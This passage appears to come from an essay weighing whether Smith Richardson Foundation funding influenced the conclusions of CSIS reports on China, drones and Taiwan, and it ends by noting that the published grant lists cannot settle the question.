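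There is less evidence that the Smith Richardson Foundation pays for particular conclusions. Its program text groups China with America's adversaries, yet both CSIS studies advise against cutting ties with China. The text also treats disruptive technologies as a leading new threat, yet Pettyjohn concluded that drones had not revolutionized war. The advice in *Smart Money* suited the American companies and business groups that helped fund the report, many of which had business in China. But Kennedy gave similar advice with the foundation as his main funder. This only slightly weakens the suspicion that corporate money explains the advice, because he had worked on the earlier series and CSIS's general funds may include corporate gifts.

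Pettyjohn's own reports can also be roughly compared. Her 2025 report with Campbell, which does not name the foundation, is more alarming than her study of Ukraine. She and Campbell warn that the United States could lose a war over Taiwan if it does not improve its defenses against drones. A change of funder does not explain the difference well, because *Swarms over the Strait*, which was also about Taiwan and which the foundation probably supported, contained much the same warning in 2024.

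A few published reports cannot show whether the foundation's preferences affected the research it funded, because it may have picked researchers whose views it already liked. A fair test would compare the proposals it accepted with those it rejected, but its published grant lists contain only the accepted ones.
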